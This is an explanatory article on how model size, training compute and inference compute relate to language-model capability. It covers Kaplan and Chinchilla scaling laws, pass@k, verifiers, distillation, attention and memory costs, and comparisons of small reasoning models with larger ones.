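# Model size, total compute and AI capability when models reason before answering

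## What do model size, total compute and the scaling hypothesis mean?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Developers describe its scale by model size and compute. Model size is the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training sets. Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train or run the model. Around 2020, ranking the leading models by size or by compute gave much the same order, so it hardly mattered which measure a forecast used. The choice matters now that some models write out their reasoning before they answer, because a small model that writes a great deal can use more arithmetic on a problem than a large model that answers at once.

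Suppose two models attempt the same mathematics problem, with numbers invented for illustration. The larger model has 70 billion parameters and answers immediately, processing 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) including the question. The smaller model has 7 billion parameters and writes several pages of working first, processing 10,000 tokens in all. Only the smaller model gets the problem right. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the larger model uses about 14 trillion operations, while the smaller one uses about 140 trillion, ten times as many, despite having a tenth of the parameters.

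Real experiments have produced similar results. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which smaller models matched or exceeded larger ones when they were given more compute at the time of use, in the form of repeated attempts. Such results raise the question of whether capability follows the number of parameters, the compute used in training, or the compute used in training and running together. Each answer gives a different forecast of what the next model will be able to do.

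### Parameters, tokens and the cost of an answer

Parameters are the numbers by which a network multiplies the signals that pass through it, and N usually denotes how many there are. Mixture-of-experts networks send each token through only some of their parts, so the compute per token depends only on the parameters in those parts, called the "active" parameters.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For each token, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the product to a running sum. Inference, which means running a trained model, therefore takes about 2N FLOPs per token, where N is the number of parameters. Training takes more because it needs a second pass through the network to work out how every parameter should change. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate that the second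 pass takes twice as much compute as the first, which brings the total to about 6N FLOPs per token of training text, or 6ND for D tokens. This total covers pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how the model answers, takes additional compute.

The 2N estimate omits the work of comparing each new token with the text before it. That work grows with the length of the text, so it matters more when a model reasons at length. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the omitted work equals the counted work once the number of tokens in the text is twelve times the network's width. For a small network with a width of 2,048, this happens at about 25,000 tokens, where the estimate is half the actual compute.

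Total compute is training compute plus inference compute, and it depends heavily on whether inference compute covers one answer or every answer the model will ever give.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes between the question and its answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so later steps can build on earlier ones, and generating each token takes another 2N FLOPs. A reasoning model is a model trained to use a long chain of thought well. Developers usually do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that succeed, or by distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar but wider change in the field, which long emphasized learning during training and now gives a growing role to what happens when someone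 queries the model.

There is a second way to spend compute on a problem, which is to let the model try several times. This is repeated sampling, and the usual measure for it is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

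A model that solves a problem one time in five has a pass@10 of about 89 per cent. Its ten attempts together use as much compute as one attempt by a model ten times its size, if the two models' attempts are equally long.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the pass@k values for its individual problems. Roberts and colleagues point out that putting the average success rate into the formula instead gives too high a number. Suppose a model always solves one problem and never solves another. Its average success rate is 50 per cent, which the formula would turn into a pass@10 of 99.9 per cent. Its true pass@10 is 50 per cent, because no number of attempts helps with the second problem.

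A high pass@k is also less useful than it looks to someone who needs one answer, because a person or a program still has to pick the correct one out of the k attempts. A verifier is a program or model that scores attempts so that the best can be chosen, such as a set of tests for a piece of code. The success rate of the whole system reaches pass@k only if the verifier never makes a mistake.

### The pretraining laws

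The first scaling laws cover only pretraining, and they predict loss. Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a text, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5 per cent for the right token.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along smooth power laws. When data was plentiful, loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters cut it by about 5 per cent. Whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide made little difference. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". For a fixed training budget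 C, they found that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about five times as large and train it on about twice as much text.

Developers made models larger without training them on much more data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and MT-NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

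Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, reached a different conclusion about how to divide compute between model size and data. They trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments during training. Developers lower it on a schedule as a run proceeds, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their runs. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model does best when the schedule ends where its data ends, so the earlier method had understated how well short runs could do. They also trained one model to each recipe at 10²¹ FLOPs. The model that followed their recipe, with 2.80 billion parameters, ended with a lower loss than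 the one that followed Kaplan's, with 4.74 billion.

Their law has the form

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for having seen only D tokens. With compute fixed at C = 6ND, a model with more parameters must train on fewer tokens, and the loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The best N therefore grows as C to the power β/(α + β). If α and β are about equal, the exponent is about one half, so a hundred times as much compute should be used to train a model with about ten times the parameters on about ten times the text. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, which meant some 20 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion for one of 67 billion.

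The published coefficients (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28) contained an error. They implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the two other methods in the same paper. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a figure in that paper and fitted the equation again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the error worse. The new fit (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658) gives about 20 tokens per parameter, with a far wider margin of error, roughly fifty times the published one for the exponent on model size. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the exercise with 115 points and found an exponent of about 0.50, with a similarly wide margin. These results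 still support increasing model size and training data in equal proportion, but the exponent is not reliable to two decimal places.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their law at full scale by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size of Gopher, with the same compute and more than four times the text. In the table, the three rows on loss are calculated for the two models using the coefficients of Besiroglu and colleagues, while the scores were measured. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. BIG-bench is a mixed collection of tasks, and the comparison used 62 of them.

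| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOPs | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs |
| Inference compute per token (2N) | 5.6 × 10¹¹ FLOPs | 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs |
| Predicted penalty for limited size | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| Predicted penalty for limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |
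| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Gopher was trained on too little data. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss, but its additional training data lowers the loss by nearly twice as much. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and lower in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also beat MT-NLG on three of the four common-sense tests with scores for both models, although MT-NLG had more than seven times the parameters and, by the 6ND formula, used nearly 50% more training compute.

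Some of Chinchilla's lead may come from other changes. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the precision with which they stored the parameters. In a trial on a model of 680 million parameters, those changes alone gave a clear improvement. The team also had only two comparable runs at large scale. Even so, these results make it hard to keep treating parameter count as a measure of capability. It had already failed as one by 2022, in comparisons between models that wrote out no long reasoning.

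The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is meant only to minimise loss for a given training budget. A developer who expects heavy use has a reason to train a smaller model on more tokens. On the refitted coefficients, a model of 35 billion parameters would reach Chinchilla's predicted loss with about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 30 per cent more compute than training Chinchilla, but generating each token would take half as much. This is called overtraining, and Roberts and colleagues note that developers now deliberately overtrain the smaller models in their families.

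Longer training does not reduce the penalty for limited size, though. On the same coefficients, that penalty is 0.18 for a model of 7 billion parameters. This is more than Chinchilla's two penalties together, so no amount of text would bring the smaller model down to Chinchilla's loss.

### The scaling hypothesis and its three versions

The scaling hypothesis is a claim about what abilities models gain as they move along the curves that the laws describe. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the writer Gwern, set it out shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3. That model was 117 times the size of its predecessor and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input. The "strong" form of the hypothesis holds that once developers have an architecture that scales, they can stop searching for one and train ever larger networks. More sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it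 is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. The "weak" form, which the essay ascribes to DeepMind, holds that compute matters a great deal but researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece.

The argument for the strong form is that a network must eventually develop something like understanding to keep reducing its loss when predicting text. It first learns which letters are common, then words, then grammar. Once it has learned these easy patterns, the remaining errors are ones that take knowledge or reasoning to avoid, such as treating a dead character as alive. Gwern found this argument logically sound but for years unconvincing, because it might have required more text than exists or networks too large to build. GPT-3 changed his mind because models kept improving with scale.

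That argument concerns only training, but an earlier essay often cited for the same idea, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), is broader. Sutton concludes from seventy years of research that general methods which exploit growing computation end up beating methods built on human knowledge of the problem. He names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning. Learning uses compute before the system is put to use, while search, in the game-playing programs he describes, uses it during play. His first example is the chess program that defeated Kasparov in 1997, which relied on massive search and very little on learning, so nearly all of its strength came from what is now called inference compute. Sutton makes no claim in the essay about the number of parameters.

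So the single phrase covers at least three claims, which differ in what they say one has to scale.

On the first version, capability follows model size. This is the reading behind headlines about parameter counts, and it ranks Gopher above Chinchilla.

The second version replaces model size with training compute. Under this version, Gopher and Chinchilla should be about equally capable because they were trained with similar amounts of compute. Explaining Chinchilla's lead requires an added condition that the developer divides the compute budget sensibly between parameters and training text. This version also assigns each trained model a single level of capability. Training compute is the same whether the model answers in a second or thinks for an hour, so it doesn't capture any difference between the two.

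In the third version, capability depends on training and inference compute together. A model's capability then varies with how much compute it may use on the problem, which explains how the small model in the opening example can beat the large one. This version still lacks an account of how the two kinds of compute trade off, since a FLOP used in training may not raise capability by the same amount as one used at inference.

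In 2020, nobody had to choose between the three versions of the scaling hypothesis, because they ranked models identically. GPT-3 and Gopher trained on the same number of tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size. Inference compute per token is also proportional to size, and so is compute per answer when models give immediate answers of similar length. Training compute was no longer proportional to size after Chinchilla, and long chains of thought did the same for compute per answer.

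### From loss to success at a task

The pretraining laws support every version of the scaling hypothesis only in part. They predict how well a model guesses the next token. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would also mean better results on useful language tasks. They thought the question important, and warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in those results. The post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, which projects GPT-3's benchmark results to larger models, notes that the benchmarks test something other than next-token prediction, so the loss laws alone don't give these projections.

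An example in Gwern's essay shows how loose the connection between loss and ability can be. One model chooses "he" or "she" at random when a sentence refers back to a woman named earlier, and another always chooses correctly. Any reader would notice the difference at once, but it changes the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, because the pronoun is a tiny part of the text. Similarly, the refitted law puts the losses of Chinchilla and Gopher 0.026 apart, a difference of little more than 1 per cent, while their MMLU scores differ by 7.6 points. Nobody could have used the law to predict whether that gap would be 2, 7.6 or 20 points. Gwern writes that he does not know what new abilities a further fall in loss would bring, and that as far as he knows nobody does.

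There is also no general theory to fill the gap. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) writes that a scaling law may summarise what happens without giving a complete causal mechanism. This is a reason for some caution in applying the curves to quantities they were never fitted to.

Repeated sampling and long reasoning widen the gap further. Pretraining researchers judge a model by its loss, while researchers who study compute at the time of use judge it by pass@k or another measure of solved problems. Roberts and colleagues cite this difference as one reason the two lines of research developed largely separately. The equation of Hoffmann and colleagues can show that a 7-billion-parameter model will never match Chinchilla at predicting text, but its only inputs are parameters and training tokens, so it doesn't account for the 10,000 tokens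 that such a model might write while working on a problem.

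## What counts towards total compute?

"Total compute" can refer to either of two quantities. Compute per answer is the inference compute that goes into a single problem, including discarded attempts and any checking. Lifetime total compute is training compute plus all the inference compute over the model's whole period of use. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) uses the second meaning and bases it on the number of tokens that the developer expects the model to process over its lifetime. With the usual estimates of 6N and 2N FLOPs per token, that gives

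lifetime total compute ≈ 6N·D_pre + 2N·D_inf,

where D_pre is the number of pretraining tokens and D_inf the number of inference tokens. Someone who already has two models and one hard problem needs to know the compute per answer. A company deciding which model to train needs the lifetime total.

### One pair of systems, two rankings

The two quantities can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Suppose a developer trains two models on 1.4 trillion tokens each, the amount DeepMind used for Chinchilla. One has 70 billion parameters and answers in 200 tokens, while the other has 7 billion parameters and reasons for 5,000 tokens.

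| | 70 billion parameters, 200 tokens | 7 billion parameters, 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per answer | 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOPs | 7.0 × 10¹³ FLOPs |
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs | 5.9 × 10²² FLOPs |
| Lifetime total after 1 billion answers | 6.2 × 10²³ FLOPs | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOPs |
| Lifetime total after 100 billion answers | 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs | 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs |

The smaller model uses more compute per answer. The two would use the same amount if the smaller model wrote 2,000 tokens, because a model with a tenth of the parameters can write ten times as many tokens for the same compute. But the smaller model took much less compute to train, so its lifetime total stays lower until each model has given about 12.6 billion answers. The claim that a small model matched a large one "with less compute" can therefore be true of lifetime compute but false of compute per answer.

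### How much longer may the smaller model reason?

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, calculated how much inference compute a small model can use before its lifetime total compute equals that of a larger one. They used this to compare a small model given extra inference compute with a model about 14 times larger that answered directly. Which model did better depended on how hard the questions were and how heavily people would use the model.

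Let the small model have N parameters and the large one M times as many. Both train on D_pre tokens, and the large model writes D_inf tokens over its lifetime. The small model writes k times as many. The lifetime totals are equal when

6MN·D_pre + 2MN·D_inf = 6N·D_pre + 2N·k·D_inf.

Dividing both sides by 2N and solving for k gives

k = M + 3(M − 1)/R, where R = D_inf/D_pre.

The first term is M because the small model uses M times less compute per token than the large model. The second term is the compute saved in training, divided by the number of tokens the large model would have written. The 3 is there because training takes three times as much compute per token as inference.

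Snell and colleagues tried three values of R. With M = 14, the small model may write about 258 times as many tokens as the large one when R is 0.16, 63 times as many when R is 0.79, and 16 times as many when R is 22. The allowance shrinks with heavier use because the fixed saving from training is spread over more answers. As R grows very large, k falls towards M, which is also the break-even point for compute per answer. In the example above, the small model writes 25 times as many tokens, and the formula gives k = 25 at R = 1.8, which the large model reaches after the same 12.6 billion answers.

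Low values of R suit a model that mainly generates training data for its own improvement, while a popular product may have an R far above 1. If a published comparison states neither R nor the number of answers it is based on, readers cannot tell how much reasoning the small model should have been allowed.

The formula also assumes that both models train on the same amount of text. Snell and colleagues chose this case because Meta's LLaMA models followed that approach, and they left scaling data with model size to later work. If the larger model had 14 times the parameters and 14 times the text, it would use 196 times the training compute. At R = 0.79, measured against the small model's training text, the allowance would rise from 63 to about 750. The larger model would also be better trained, and so harder to match.

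Roberts and colleagues avoid the exchange by setting separate budgets for training and inference. Within the same inference budget, a smaller model gets more attempts at each problem. This method needs no estimate of R, but it can't show whether moving compute from one budget to the other would help.

### Verifiers, teachers and practice attempts

The formulas above leave out several uses of compute, mostly by the small model that reasons, so they underestimate that model's total compute.

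Running a verifier takes compute too. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, studied verifiers that are themselves language models and write out their reasoning about each solution before judging it. Suppose a model with P parameters writes S solutions of T_S tokens each and then checks every solution V times, using T_V tokens per check. The inference compute is

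2P(T_S·S + T_V·S·V).

In one of their set-ups, a check could be twice as long as a solution, so a candidate with 32 checks would take 65 times as much compute as the solution alone. They compared this method with majority voting, which takes the most common answer. On competition mathematics problems, with a model of 8 billion parameters, the verifier matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, but needed eight times as much compute once the checks were counted. It needed 128 times as much to improve on voting's best result by 3.8 per cent. Their formula still omits the verifier's training, which used example checks written by a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

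Snell and colleagues leave out a different kind of compute, the sampling used to estimate how difficult each question is for the model. Their method chooses a strategy for each question based on this estimate, which takes 2,048 sampled answers, eight times the maximum of 256 in their search experiments. They acknowledge the omission and note that a working system could use the same samples both to estimate difficulty and to find an answer. The omission favours the small model in their comparison, since the large one answers without estimating difficulty first.

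In distillation, the student's training compute leaves out the compute used to train and run the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) divides the total into training the student, running the teacher to produce the student's targets, and training the teacher. It considers four cases, in which the student's compute budget covers neither of the teacher's two parts, only one of them, or both. For a 70-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, training the student takes 5.9 × 10²² FLOPs, running the teacher takes 2.0 × 10²³, and training the teacher takes 5.9 × 10²³. The total is about 14 times the student's own training compute.

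That calculation applies when the teacher supplies probabilities for every token of the pretraining text. A student can also learn to reason from a far smaller set of worked solutions. One such set, OpenR1-Math, contains 220,000 examples written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. If each example were 5,000 tokens long and the teacher had 70 billion parameters, generating the set would take about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or roughly 0.25% of the student's pretraining compute. Nearly all of the teacher's compute in this case goes into its own training.

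Whether to count the teacher's training towards the student's total compute depends on what else the teacher is used for. Busbridge and colleagues trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that if a developer must train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training produces a better model for the same total compute. If the teacher already exists or will serve many students, distillation is more efficient up to a limit that rises with the student's size. A developer who already has a teacher can reasonably ignore the compute used to train it, but an estimate of the compute it took to produce a given capability has to include it, because the student could not have been produced without the teacher.

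The pretraining formula also leaves out the compute used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own practice attempts, or rollouts. Writing a rollout takes 2N FLOPs per token, and learning from it takes about another 6N. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on a model with 8 billion parameters. The conversion to FLOPs depends on the chip and how well the software uses it. An Nvidia H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed would do about 3.6 × 10²² FLOPs in that time, enough to pretrain the same model on about 740 billion tokens. Comparisons that leave out post-training on this scale understate the compute behind reasoning models of any size, which favours them over models that never had it.

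### Attention, memory and waiting time

Attention, the comparison of each new token with the earlier ones, is the work that the 2N estimate omits. Two recent papers, *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) and Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, use the same correction. With L tokens already in the text, the next one costs

2N + 4 × layers × heads per layer × head size × L,

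where the heads are the units that carry out the comparisons. In Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, attention costs as much as the rest of the network once the text reaches about 30,500 tokens. In the 70-billion-parameter version, this takes about 53,400 tokens.

Each token attends to all the tokens before it, so the attention compute for a whole chain of thought grows with the square of its length. For the 8-billion-parameter model, attention adds about 8 per cent to the compute needed to generate 5,000 tokens, but 82 per cent to the compute needed to generate 50,000. Making the chain ten times longer multiplies the total compute by about 17, whereas ten separate attempts of 5,000 tokens would use only ten times as much as one. Leaving attention out of the total favours the model that reasons longest, which in these comparisons is usually the small one.

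Developers can avoid much of this growth. In *InftyThink*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason in short segments, starting each one from a summary of the progress so far. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote more tokens on average than one trained to reason without breaks (about 6,750 against 5,990), but it took less time per problem and answered more accurately. Comparing the two methods by token count alone would wrongly suggest that the segmented one used more compute.

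Active parameters are the right ones to count when estimating a mixture-of-experts model's arithmetic, but counting only those understates its other requirements. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. The hardware still has to store all 30 billion, and activating fewer of them doesn't reduce the compute that attention needs. Calling the model a 3-billion-parameter model can also make it seem that a very small model has beaten a large one.

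FLOP counts leave out memory traffic. A chip must fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and Singh calculates that an H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A model writing for one user needs only about one operation per byte, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. Companies reduce this waste by serving many users together, so that the chip fetches each parameter once for all of them. But each user's text has its own KV cache, which stores the results from earlier tokens that attention needs, and the chip must fetch each cache separately. Singh calculates that with 32 users at once, the caches account for more traffic than the parameters after about 3,800 tokens for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and about 13,400 for the 70-billion-parameter version. These figures come from hardware specifications, not measurements.

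In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) convert memory traffic into an equivalent number of FLOPs and add it to the arithmetic. Small models lose much of their advantage on this measure, because their caches are not much smaller than those of large models. Within the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters increases the cache by only 18 per cent. If compute depended only on parameters, a 4-billion-parameter model could generate about 24,000 tokens with the compute that a 14-billion-parameter model uses for 8,000. With long texts, where attention and its memory traffic dominate, the smaller model can generate only about 9,000.

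This result assumes a busy data centre. On a personal computer with one user, fetching the parameters can take most of the time, and Sadhukhan and colleagues accept that smaller models may suit that setting better. They also find that sparse attention, in which each token looks back at only some of the earlier ones, makes small models competitive again over a wider range of compute budgets. A FLOP comparison that ignores memory therefore favours the small model by an amount that depends on the hardware, software and number of users.

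Latency, or waiting time, has to be measured separately from total compute because a model writes a chain of thought one token after another. On an Nvidia B200, a chip that can fetch 8 trillion bytes per second, fetching the parameters for a single user takes 17.5 milliseconds per token for the larger model in the table and 1.75 for the smaller one. Ignoring caches, the larger model's 200 tokens take 3.5 seconds and the smaller model's 5,000 take almost nine. If the smaller model instead made 25 attempts of 200 tokens in parallel, it would use the same 7 × 10¹³ FLOPs but finish in about a third of a second, because each fetch would serve all 25 attempts. Comparing systems by FLOPs alone therefore favours long chains of thought over both larger models and parallel attempts.

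### How should a developer divide the budget?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, argues in *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* that developers who can trade training compute for inference compute should use similar amounts of each. It relies on a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson of methods that save one kind of compute by using more of the other. As a rule of thumb, they estimated that each method can save about an order of magnitude of either kind in exchange for somewhat more than an order of magnitude of the other. Epoch AI simplifies this to an even trade.

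Suppose a company uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOPs) for training and 100 for inference. If training with ten times as much compute let it provide the same quality with a tenth of the inference compute, the total would fall from 101 zettaFLOPs to 20. When training uses more compute than inference, the company could instead lower the total by training less and using more compute for inference. If increasing one by any factor reduces the other by the same factor, the total is lowest when the two are equal.

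The result changes only moderately if the trade is uneven. Let β orders of magnitude of training compute replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute. The developer can then move from training compute T and inference compute I to any pair (T·10^(−βt), I·10^(αt)) without changing performance. If the starting point is already the cheapest, a small move in either direction must leave the total unchanged, which requires

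αI = βT.

Training's share of the budget is therefore α/(α + β). If a tenfold increase in training compute can replace a hundredfold increase in inference compute, training should get two thirds of the budget. One kind of spending would be ten times the other only if α and β differed by a factor of ten, and Epoch AI finds no support for that in the methods it reviews.

The argument holds only if developers can trade training compute against inference compute near their actual budget, though not necessarily at every scale. It could fail if developers have already used every known way of saving inference compute and inference still takes up most of the total. Epoch AI also assumes that developers can predict demand, and it leaves out memory limits and the falling price of compute, which makes later inference cheaper than training today. In a later analysis, Epoch AI repeats that the exchange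 rate is uncertain and that the trade usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude.

Inference here means the compute for all users together. A company could reach the same total with many short answers or fewer long ones, so using equal compute for training and inference does not determine how long a model should reason about a single problem. It does imply R = 3, or three inference tokens for every pretraining token, because inference takes a third as much compute per token as training. OpenAI was close to this ratio according to the rough and now old figures that Epoch AI starts from, which are about 36 trillion tokens generated a year and about 10 trillion used to train a model. The matching formula then becomes 2M − 1, so a model 14 times smaller could write 27 times as many tokens as the large one for the same lifetime compute.

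## When does a small model that reasons beat a large one that answers at once?

With the same lifetime compute, a model with one-fourteenth of the parameters can write about 16 to 258 times as many tokens as the large one, depending on how heavily people use it. The small model can catch up only if the extra tokens improve its answers enough.

Most early experiments did not use reasoning models. Instead, the small model used its extra tokens to make many attempts, revise its answers, or search for a solution guided by a verifier. The large model usually wrote one solution by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step. That solution could include a few lines of working, so "answering at once" here means writing one short solution with no second try.

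### How far do repeated attempts go?

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and measured coverage (another name for pass@k). They tested Meta's Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems (the simple GSM8K and the harder MATH), programming contests, and formal proofs that a computer can check. They also gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults reported in software projects. With one attempt each, OpenAI's GPT-4o beat all three models on every test they took, but with enough attempts all three passed its single-attempt scores.

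Some very weak models improved most. Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, solved 0.27 per cent of MATH problems at the first attempt, but solved 57 per cent at least once in 10,000 attempts. Gemma-2B rose from 0.02 to 7.1 per cent on the programming contests. However, repetition helps only if each attempt has some realistic chance of success. None of the eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved a single contest problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that they saw too little code in training.

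For most models and tests, coverage c after k attempts roughly followed

c ≈ exp(a·k^b),

where a and b are fitted numbers. The fit is looser than for the pretraining laws. When Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of k, models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. A smaller model therefore needs a roughly constant multiple of the larger one's attempts to reach the same coverage. If that multiple is below the ratio of their costs per attempt, the smaller model is the cheaper way to get there.

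When both Llama models made repeated attempts within the same inference budget, the smaller one always had higher coverage on the mathematics problems and formal proofs, but the larger one was almost always the better choice on the programming contests.

### Choosing one answer from many

For formal proofs, a proof checker can find the correct attempt. The mathematics problems have no such tool, so something else has to choose.

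Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing a final answer from many attempts: taking the most common answer, taking the answer a verifier scored highest, and holding a vote weighted by those scores. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 128 MATH problems, using a hundred times as much compute to go from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised coverage from 82.9 to 98.44 per cent, leaving only two problems without a correct attempt. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from any of the three methods was less than one percentage point, from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent.

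Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, proved why voting stops improving. As the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of majority voting approaches

the share of problems for which the correct answer is the model's most probable answer,

where the probability of an answer is the sum over every chain of reasoning that leads to it. The remaining gap shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, so most of the benefit comes early.

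Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 30 per cent of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. Ten attempts have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one correct answer. But choosing the most common answer becomes more likely to select the wrong one as the number of attempts grows.

Weighted voting has a similar limit, except that each answer's probability is multiplied by the average verifier score of the solutions that reach it. If the correct answer has probability 0.3 and a wrong answer has 0.4, average scores of 0.8 and 0.5 give totals of 0.24 and 0.20, so the correct answer wins. If correct solutions average only 0.6, their total is 0.18 and the wrong answer wins. Weighted voting can therefore choose the wrong answer to a particular problem even when the verifier is better than chance.

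Wu and colleagues found that smaller Pythia models did better on GSM8K when the inference budget was small. As the budget grew, their accuracy levelled off and larger models overtook them. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter version of the mathematics model Llemma stayed ahead of the 34-billion-parameter version at budgets up to the compute the smaller model uses to generate 128 solutions. Wu and colleagues argue that practical budgets are usually below the point where the larger model overtakes the smaller one. Their search method, REBASE, scores partial solutions and generates more continuations of the promising ones. With REBASE, the smaller Llemma was competitive with the larger one while using half the FLOPs.

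Better verifiers may be possible. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had led to correct answers on GSM8K, including some on problems the model seldom solved. More than 90 per cent of the chains were sound, so a good enough verifier could recognise most of these correct answers by checking the reasoning.

### A model fourteen times larger

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025; revised version) combined these methods and compared the result with a larger model on equal lifetime compute. The experiment used Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 problems from MATH. The researchers chose mathematics because they expected extra inference compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the hard part is drawing inferences from it.

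Their first method was search with a process reward model, a verifier that scores each step of a solution as well as the final answer. To train it, they sampled continuations from each step and estimated how often these reached the right answer. They had earlier tried training on a public collection of human judgements about GPT-4's solutions, but even simple sampling could exploit the resulting verifier.

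With this verifier, the researchers compared three procedures. Best-of-N generates complete solutions and uses the scores to choose among their answers. Beam search generates several versions of the next step, keeps those with the highest scores and continues from there. Lookahead search generates a few steps further before scoring each version. Beam search did best on small compute budgets, but fell behind best-of-N as the budget grew towards 256 solutions. Lookahead search generally did worst at a given budget. This is probably because intensive search tends to select solutions that the verifier scores too highly. Some of the selected solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, while others were only one or two steps long.

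The second method was revision. Asking a model to correct itself had worked poorly in earlier research, so Snell and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S* on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. The trained model could improve its own attempts, but it also turned about 38 per cent of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision. The researchers therefore used a verifier or a majority vote to choose among all the versions. A series of revisions did slightly better than the same number of independent attempts.

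The best method depended on how hard the question was for the model. The researchers sorted the questions into five equal groups by the model's success rate. In the two easiest groups, beam search lowered accuracy as the budget grew. It helped in the third and fourth, where the model seldom found the right answer unaided. In the hardest group, no search method made much progress. With revision, easy questions did best when the whole budget went into one series of revisions, while harder ones also needed several independent starts. Choosing the best approach for each group matched or nearly matched best-of-N with up to four times less compute.

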